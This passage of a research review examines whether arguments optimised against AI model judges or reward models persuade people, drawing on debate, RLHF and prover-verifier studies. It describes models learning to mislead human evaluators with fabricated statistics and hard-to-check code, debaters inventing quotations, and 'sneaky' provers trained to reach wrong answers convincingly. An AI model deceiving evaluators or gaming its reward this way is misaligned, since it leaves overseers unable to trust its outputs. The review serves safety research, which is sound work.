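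Noise in the human scores probably also weakened their match with the model scores. Only three people rated each argument, and most of their ratings barely changed. If the averages from two such groups correlated at only 0.3, to use an invented figure, even a model that perfectly predicted every argument's true average effect would correlate with the measured scores at no more than $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$. The result is a reason to distrust automated scores, but we can't tell from it how much the models and people really differed.

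### Perceived strength

Judging which of two arguments is more persuasive seems to be easier for models. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to study what makes an argument effective, and checked one of them, GPT-5-mini, against 288 people. Each person compared ten of 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and had to choose one argument from each pair. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority in 72.0% of the pairs, while two people who compared the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time.

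It would be wrong to conclude that the model understood people better than they understood each other. The 72% is agreement with a majority, and the 56% is agreement with one other person, which is harder to achieve. To put them on the same footing, suppose that every pair of arguments split the readers equally unevenly, with a share $m$ choosing the more popular argument. Two readers agree if both choose it or both reject it, so

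$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.56,$$

which gives $m\approx0.67$. A typical person would then match the majority 67% of the time, not far below the model's 72%. And the model would match a randomly chosen person

$$0.72\times0.67+0.28\times0.33\approx0.57$$

of the time, almost exactly as often as another person would.

On this reading, GPT-5-mini was about as good a judge as an ordinary participant. Bamberger and colleagues also tested this by leaving out one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with everyone else. The model did at least as well as the omitted person 84.1% of the time. But with only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 72% is about 12 points. All the arguments also took the same side on one subject, so the experiment can't show whether models and people agree when choosing between a sound argument and a misleading one.

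When people agree on 56% of choices between two options, $\kappa$ is about 0.12, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues found between models and posters in their study of Reddit replies. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, because one involves choosing the more persuasive of two arguments and the other involves changing one's mind. Still, a model's low agreement with a single person may mostly reflect how much people disagree about arguments. A model that predicts one reader poorly can still be useful for predicting what most readers prefer.

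### Correctness

What matters most for debate training is whether a debate leads the judge to the right answer. Carro and colleagues tested this on 10 scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Participants chose an answer to a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft (the correct answer) or only supported exploratory research.

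Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The debate group's accuracy rose by 18.8 points more than the consultancy group's, but it ended only 8.9 points higher because it had started about 10 points lower. Some of the debate group's improvement might have happened without a debate. People who guess between two answers are right half the time on average, so if the group's starting score of 41% was partly bad luck, it could have improved just by guessing again.

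The final accuracy is also less impressive than the gain. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. At that size, the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about 10 points, so these judges may have ended up no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. In a separate group, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. The 95% interval for the final accuracy was 49% to 67%, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. The researchers point out that the group did about as well as people who answered the question they had seen debated, but the interval for that difference, from 15 points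 worse to 13 points better, is too wide to show that the benefit carried over.

The model judges started from a very different position, since they already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
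| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained the most points, but they also had by far the most room to improve. Debate produced a net reduction of about 28% in their errors (16.3/58.7) and about 37% in GPT-5.2's (5.6/15.2), so by this measure GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did. Room to improve is harder to use as an explanation for the losses by Gemma, a small open model, because it started with more correct answers than people and finished with fewer.

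To make the model judges' starting accuracy more similar, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the subject and half to hold a true one. The models then started at between 50% and 54% accuracy. Debate raised accuracy significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (by about 10 points) and GPT-4o (by 7), but not for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are limited evidence of whether models learn from a debate, because the instructions told them both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been keeping to its assigned belief as instructed.

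Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. In an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate helped both human and model judges, who couldn't see the text being debated. If Carro and colleagues are right, what a judge already knows may matter more than whether the judge is human.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

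Two judges can be equally accurate but wrong about different questions, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether they respond to the same arguments. To test that, researchers need both to judge the same cases. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o, supplied with scientific sources, argued before 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptical. The debates had three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

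The researchers then gave the same debates and consultancies to model judges. In debates, the models and people reached the same verdict 67.9% of the time. Both were right about 70% of the time, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed in about

$$0.70\times0.70+0.30\times0.30=58\%$$

of cases. The extra 10 points show that they tended to be right and wrong about the same claims. That could be because the same arguments swayed them, or because some claims are easy for everyone.

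In consultancy, agreement between model judges and people was only 52.2%, which is not significantly better than chance. Model judges' verdicts therefore helped predict how people would decide debates, but were almost no help with one-sided cases, which most persuasion experiments use.

When Rahman and colleagues gave the models the human judges' demographic details and beliefs, agreement rose to 64.7% in consultancy but stayed about the same in debates, at 66.1%. Yet these models were more accurate than people in debates, reaching 78.5% when the debaters also knew the judge's profile. So making a judge more accurate doesn't necessarily make it respond more like a person.

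The human results also show that having an opponent helps protect people from being misled. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which has no opponent, left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, 74.7% of judges who had started out wrong switched, but so did 50.7% of those who had started out right.

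Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.9 points for the mainstream group and 7.0 for the sceptics. The groups differed in the first comparison because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. So there is little sign here that prior beliefs stop people from learning from a debate.

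### Checking a claim or taking the critic's word for it

A judge who reads that a solution fails on a particular input can check the solution on that input, or can just note that the critic found an error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) liken the second response to treating the critic's speech as testimony. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

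Adding a critic clearly helped three of the five judges and made no detectable difference to the other two. The three it helped usually worked through the problem themselves. At least 91% of their correct verdicts in debates included some independent checking. The other two checked less when a critic was present. The share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for the small model Qwen3-4B.

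These judges may also have had little to gain from listening to their critics, who were no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions. With five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of judges failing to check from the effect of critics lacking useful information.

Even a judge that appears to check the solution may be following the critic. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that Qwen3.5-35B, one of the judges that had benefited, was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since problems that fool a strong critic are probably harder for everyone. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution.

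The critics in these experiments were free to agree with a correct solution and had no reward for attacking it. A commenter on the post objected that this made the set-up more like a single grader with some help than an adversarial debate. A critic trained to win could exploit a judge that accepts its claims without checking them, as some critics in the study by Kenton and colleagues did by inventing quotations.

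People may well share this weakness, since participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. A confident but unsupported claim could therefore persuade both people and model judges. People may lack the time or knowledge to check it, while a model judge may be able to check it but not do so.

Model judges are also sensitive to things that should make no difference, such as the order of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 model versions opposing arguments about 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Kenton and colleagues trained on repeated votes from one judge, which doesn't remove any preference the judge has for whoever speaks last.

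The same experiments show that a model that is hard to persuade in a debate can be easy to persuade in a conversation. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least persuadable judge when it saw both sides, because its verdicts hardly depended on which advocate was better. But when Suttle and Lillis gave it only the argument against its initial decision, it changed that decision 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw only the opposing argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. Perhaps it treated the new argument as a sign that the user disagreed and deferred out of politeness, which it couldn't do with two opposing advocates.

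### Training hard for one judge

Suppose that a model judge's preferences overlap partly with people's. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across arguments, between the judge's score and people's average response. If both follow a bell curve, then selecting arguments for a high score with the judge produces

$$\text{gain with people}=\rho\times\text{gain with the judge},$$

with each gain in standard deviations. The best of 100 arguments scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average with the judge. If $\rho$ is 0.3, people would find it about 0.75 standard deviations more persuasive than average. Even a mediocre judge can therefore be useful for choosing among arguments that a model would have written anyway.

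Training can go wrong where this kind of selection works, because training produces arguments unlike those used to measure $\rho$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better evidence can add up to 10 points with both the judge and people, while flattering the judge adds points only with the judge. Early in training, the model finds better evidence and gains 10 points with both. Once it has used the best evidence available, it learns flattery, which raises its gain with the judge to 20 points but leaves its gain with people at 10. If the flattery replaces evidence worth 4 points with people, the gain with people falls to 6, while the gain with the judge stays at 20 as long as the flattery makes up for the lost evidence.

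A researcher who tested the model on people only early in training would therefore overestimate how well later gains carry over. Testing it on people at several stages would be safer, because the researcher could see when their scores start to diverge from the model judge's. Using a second model judge could fail to reveal this divergence if both judges had the same preferences, as the two GPT-4 judges in Arnesen and colleagues' study may have.

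Closer agreement between the model judge and people wouldn't make debate training safe either. If both trust confident claims that they haven't checked, training on the judge would make the model better at misleading people. The model would then do well on any measure of whether its persuasiveness transfers from the judge to people, because the same unchecked claims would mislead both.

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse juries could reduce the risk of a dishonest debater winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. In their experiments, panels of seven model judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the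 time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured correct answers.

Those debaters weren't trained against the panel, so the experiment doesn't show how well a panel would judge debaters who were. A mixed panel can outvote one model's unusual preference, but not a preference that most models share. The Reddit replies suggest that such shared preferences exist, because the models as a group favoured arguments that stayed close to the original post, while people preferred arguments that added something new.

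## Does optimising against a model of the audience make arguments more convincing to people?

The most direct test would be to train a model to win debates before a model judge, then compare how well it and an untrained copy persuade people. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters but tested them only on other models. A few other experiments come close. In each, researchers used a program in place of an audience to train a model or choose among its replies, and people then read some of the results.

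Some of the stand-ins for the audience were trained on people's opinions or verdicts, one was trained on an answer key, and others were ordinary language models. A stand-in trained on data from people should be a better guide to persuading them than a model judge that wasn't. Success with such a stand-in would therefore show what optimisation can achieve, without showing whether debate training achieves the same.

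### Stand-ins that learned from people

For their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach it to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection did not train the persuading model.

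Selecting replies raised the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the choice of replies must have caused the gain.

Commercial models gained much less. Selection made no difference to them in one experiment (−0.08 points, with 12 candidates per turn) and added 0.80 points in the next (with 20), for a weighted average of 0.63. The extra candidates probably explain little of that difference, because if the predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies scores about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 20 about 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that developers' training makes these models' replies to the same message more alike,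 leaving less to choose from.

If they are right, much of the gain for the open models may have come from avoiding bad replies. Small models sometimes write muddled or irrelevant replies that almost any competent judge would reject. An ordinary model judge might have made many of the same choices as the reward model without having learned how people react. To test this, an unmodified GPT-4o could choose among the same candidate replies.

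Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The method could probably persuade people more than it did here, because it chose only among replies written under one instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across instructions would work better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, went further and trained the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, developers first train a reward model on people's ratings and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at seeming right.

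The rewards came from three sources. Two were reward models for questions about stories from QuALITY, the collection that Arnesen and colleagues used. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments, collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models. For programming problems, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

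The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes to check each answer against the story, and the students had ten minutes to check each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how their verdicts changed after the model's training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

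| Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preferences from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. Afterwards it argued consistently. It made up evidence both before and after training, but the made-up evidence became more plausible. In one answer about academic publishing, it gave statistics on the economic benefits of open access, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

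After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

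Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So extra training on the same problems doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong outputs. The imperfect rewards are the likely cause.

### Does the criticism of this experiment matter here?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the code behind these results. The reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model in training saw only a short piece of it, which in 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the model had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna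 and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that could take in the whole story and letting it reason before it answered. They also showed the story to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The programming task had a milder version of this problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard for people to check. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were part of the design, because human evaluators also work with incomplete information.

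The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is much less of a problem for the finding that matters for transfer, which is that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model had learned to score well with a program, however unrealistic that program was. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would have accepted more wrong answers from the model in the corrected version.

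The experiment is closest to consultancy with a judge who has nothing to check the argument against. The flaw does make it more like debate training in one respect, because a debate judge often can't see the story either. But a debate judge in the reading task gets quotations and an opponent's arguments, and these reward models had neither.

Like the reward models, the evaluators had to rely heavily on how convincing the argument sounded. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute gets through only a fifth of that in the three minutes the evaluators had. People with an hour to read might have been much harder to mislead.

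### Ordinary language models as judges

Khan and colleagues' own experiment had an opponent and a judge that had learned nothing special about people. The debates were about stories the judge couldn't read, much like the task Arnesen and colleagues later used. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, picked the one it predicted a judge would find most persuasive. A program marked whether each quotation actually appeared in the story. After three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, the judge chose an answer.

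In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time under the same three conditions.

These figures show that people can learn a lot from debates between models. But they don't show that picking the best of 16 arguments helped, because every debater in the test had its arguments picked this way. Selection also strengthens both sides, so the judge's accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same even if each debater became far more persuasive.

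The trial rounds before the final test give a rough idea of what selection did. The earliest used GPT-4 with no selection, and later ones used the best of 4 arguments or a critic to improve them. In all rounds with GPT-4 models, people who judged debates without taking part were 86% to 92% accurate, so there is no sign of a large benefit. A gain of several points could easily have gone unnoticed, because the questions, instructions and models changed from round to round. There was also little room to improve, since people who can read the whole text get about 89% of such questions right.

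Khan and colleagues compared levels of selection using model judges. Stronger selection made these judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. If people respond similarly, optimising a debater for a model judge would inform them when the debater faces an opponent but mislead them when it argues alone. The second case resembles the worry about deploying a trained debater as an ordinary chatbot, but there is no equivalent comparison with people.

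The nearest thing to a human measure of persuasiveness comes from a separate trial with weaker debaters. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale, which was developed for chess and turns the difference between two ratings into an expected win rate:

$$P(\text{1 beats 2})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

When models judged the debates, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 had 79 and GPT-3.5 had −60. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore beat Claude in 59% of debates, and Claude should beat GPT-3.5 in 69%. Judging by how people responded to the three models as consultants, they also found GPT-4 Turbo the most persuasive. But they responded to Claude and GPT-3.5 in much the same way, even though the ratings of those two models were further apart than those of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude.

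Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. The evidence is thin, because the trial with the two weaker models had only 519 verdicts, spread over several formats, and used different questions from the main test. The trial also compared different models, so it doesn't show how one model's persuasiveness changes when a judge selects its arguments.

Selection for a model judge increased the average number of genuine quotations that debaters used, which people value. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also found that when people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the debater with the right answer had used its evidence poorly in 67% of cases. A model judge that rewards better quotations should therefore also help a debater persuade people.

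How well selection works still depends on how closely the selector matches the judge. GPT-4 Turbo was a less accurate judge when an earlier version of GPT-4 without chat training chose the arguments, and its accuracy rose less clearly with stronger selection. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences. The selector was also biased towards the answer labelled A, so poor choices may account for part of the difference. Even so, if two closely related models disagree this much, a model can't perfectly substitute for a person.

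### Training against a model persuadee

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained persuaders on a language model's stated opinions instead of a judge's verdicts. The persuadee was Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions to begin by disagreeing with the claim. After each exchange, it rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues combined the two ratings, $s_Q$ and $s_{\neg Q}$, into a score between 0 and 1:

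$$S=0.5+\frac{s_Q-s_{\neg Q}}{8}.$$

Because $S$ also takes into account the rating of the opposite claim, a persuadee that agrees with everything does not look persuaded. The reward for a successful argument was the rise in $S$ divided by the largest rise still possible. For example, if a persuadee rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, $S$ is 0.25. If an argument moves both ratings to 2, $S$ rises to 0.5, and the reward is 0.25/0.75, or one third.

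Han and colleagues trained two small models with this reward. They also trained versions with an aid called ToMAP, in which the persuader lists likely objections and a separate program estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one. They tested every version on the persuadee used in training and on two models not used in training. The table shows the gain in agreement over the untrained model, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of topics.

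| Persuader | Training | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reward only | 6.3 | 7.5 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With ToMAP | 10.8 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reward only | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With ToMAP | 13.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

These results give a rough measure of transfer between model audiences, calculated from raw points instead of standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with the reward alone, transfer was 7.5/6.3, or about 1.2, to Llama 3.1 and −5.3/6.3, or about −0.8, to Phi-4. For Llama 3.2 trained the same way, transfer to Phi-4 was about 1.05. So the same method made Llama 3.2 more persuasive to Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-3B less persuasive.

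Success with one new audience is therefore weak evidence about the next. Tests on Llama 3.1 alone would have made the trained Qwen model's skill appear to carry over completely. The ToMAP aid removed the loss with Phi-4, which suggests that the reward alone had taught the Qwen persuader something suited to particular audiences. Without the aid, training also made that persuader more repetitive, which is one possible reason for the loss.

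People took part in this study only as observers. Han and colleagues picked 100 conversations, 20 for each of the five opinions the persuadee could end with, and asked human experts to infer the persuadee's final opinion from the text. The experts were right 78% of the time (Cohen's $\kappa$ = 0.725).

Han and colleagues take this as support for using models as persuadees. It does show that the persuadee's ratings reflect what it wrote in the conversation. But a reader can see that someone else has accepted an argument without being convinced by it themselves. The experts never reported their own opinions on the claims, so the experiment does not show whether the trained persuaders would have changed those opinions.

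### A judge that learns from the answer key

Training against a model can also make it easier for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

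In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using the answer key. The prover was then trained in two roles, a helpful one that should solve the problem correctly and a sneaky one that should reach a wrong answer convincingly. The next verifier trained partly on these solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it could learn the prover's tricks. In debate training, by contrast, Arnesen et al. and Kenton et al. left their judges unchanged.

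The prover's reward depended on both the verifier and the answer key. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts in the same batch, including that one. Then

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\-V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't,}\\-1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose three solutions get scores of 5, 4 and 0, so that $V'$ is 2, 1 and −3, and only the second is correct. In the helpful role, the rewards are −2, 1 and −1, so the convincing wrong solution gets a lower reward than the unconvincing one. In the sneaky role, the rewards would be 2, −1 and −1.

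Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. When training rewarded only correctness, the prover solved more problems, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. It started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible.

Training with the verifier avoided this. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Its final solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. The prover still solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

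Sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, which would mean that skill at deceiving a small model also carries over to deceiving people. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Its ten participants judged the rounds in order over about a month, so their accuracy may have fallen because they were tired.

The same pilot included a version of the training closer to debate, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score, with no check against the answer key. After three rounds, people were not significantly better at judging the prover's solutions, though the pilot may have had too few participants to detect an improvement. The result raises the possibility that people benefited in the main experiment because the reward penalised convincing mistakes. A debate judge can penalise such mistakes only if it recognises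 them.

The size of the verifier mattered too. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, the prover's solutions became rambling and repetitive. The solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and that verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

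A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The rewritten solutions looked more legible and the system's accuracy didn't fall, but the paper leaves measuring the improvement with people to future work.

### Can we calculate transfer to people?

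Transfer, as defined at the start, is the gain with people divided by the gain with the model, both in standard deviations. The data from the political conversations come closest to providing these two numbers. If people's final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, a gain of 2.32 points is about 0.09 standard deviations.

To measure transfer, this should be divided by the rise in the reward model's predictions for whole conversations, relative to how much those predictions vary between conversations. Dividing it instead by the 1.6 standard deviations that separate the best of 12 replies from the average one gives about 0.06, which looks like almost no transfer. But the 1.6 is based on the spread among replies to one message, which may matter very little compared with how much people differ from one another. Suppose (with an invented number) that the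 replies available at some point differ in their true effect by a standard deviation of only one point. Choosing the best one with a perfect reward model would then gain just 1.6 points, or 0.06 standard deviations of opinion, and dividing by 1.6 would put transfer at only 0.04.

We can put a lower limit on the gain with people in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. A yes-or-no verdict can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the increases in approval of 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points are at least 0.12, 0.19 and 0.29 standard deviations. To calculate transfer, we would only need the rise in reward in the same units. As an invented example, if the share of programs passing the two easy tests had risen from 50% to 80%, the gain with the stand-in would be 0.6 standard deviations and transfer would be about 0.5.

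Khan and colleagues did not test whether people find the same debater more convincing with selection than without it. Consultancy would be the best format for this test because it has no equally improved opponent to cancel out the gain.

The results from Kirchner and colleagues don't fit the formula, because they measured how well people distinguish right from wrong, and transfer concerns how far people move towards the model's side. If half of the solutions are correct, and people accept a share $a_c$ of the correct ones and $a_w$ of the wrong ones, then

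$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{a_c+(1-a_w)}{2},\qquad \text{approval}=\frac{a_c+a_w}{2}.$$

Suppose training raises $a_c$ from 70% to 80% and lowers $a_w$ from 30% to 20%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, while approval stays at 50%. The training has carried over usefully to people, but a formula based on average persuasion would give a transfer of zero.

This also explains how training against a stand-in could make people worse judges in one experiment and better ones in another. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval from programs that couldn't reliably recognise mistakes, so $a_w$ rose. Kirchner and colleagues penalised the helpful prover for convincing mistakes. Both kinds of training changed how people responded, so a single number for transfer should be reported alongside separate figures for right and wrong answers.

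In the table, no experiment combines training, an opponent, an ordinary model judge and a human comparison with an untrained copy.

| Study | Optimisation | What the stand-in learned from | Test with people | Result with people | Distance from debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Picking the best of at least 12 replies per turn | Opinion changes in 56,283 conversations | Political opinions after a conversation | +2.32 points for open models, +0.63 for commercial ones | No opponent, no training of the persuader, and a stand-in that learned from people |
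| Wen and colleagues | Training | Human verdicts or preferences; for programs, a rule based on two easy tests | Checking answers in 3 minutes or programs in 10 | People accepted 18 to 24 points more of the wrong outputs | No opponent, and rewards designed to imitate people |
| Khan and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 arguments | No special training (GPT-4 Turbo) | Choosing an answer without seeing the story | 88% correct after debate, 78% after consultancy; effect of selection unknown | Same format, but no training of the debaters |
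| Kirchner and colleagues | Training in rounds | Correct and incorrect solutions, with an answer key | Checking a solution in 45 seconds | Helpful solutions became easier to judge | No opponent's reply, and a reward that uses the answer key |
| Han and colleagues | Training | No special training (Qwen2.5-7B) | Inferring the persuadee's opinion from 100 conversations | 78% correct; effect on people's own opinions unknown | No separate judge, and a reward for changing the persuadee's opinion |
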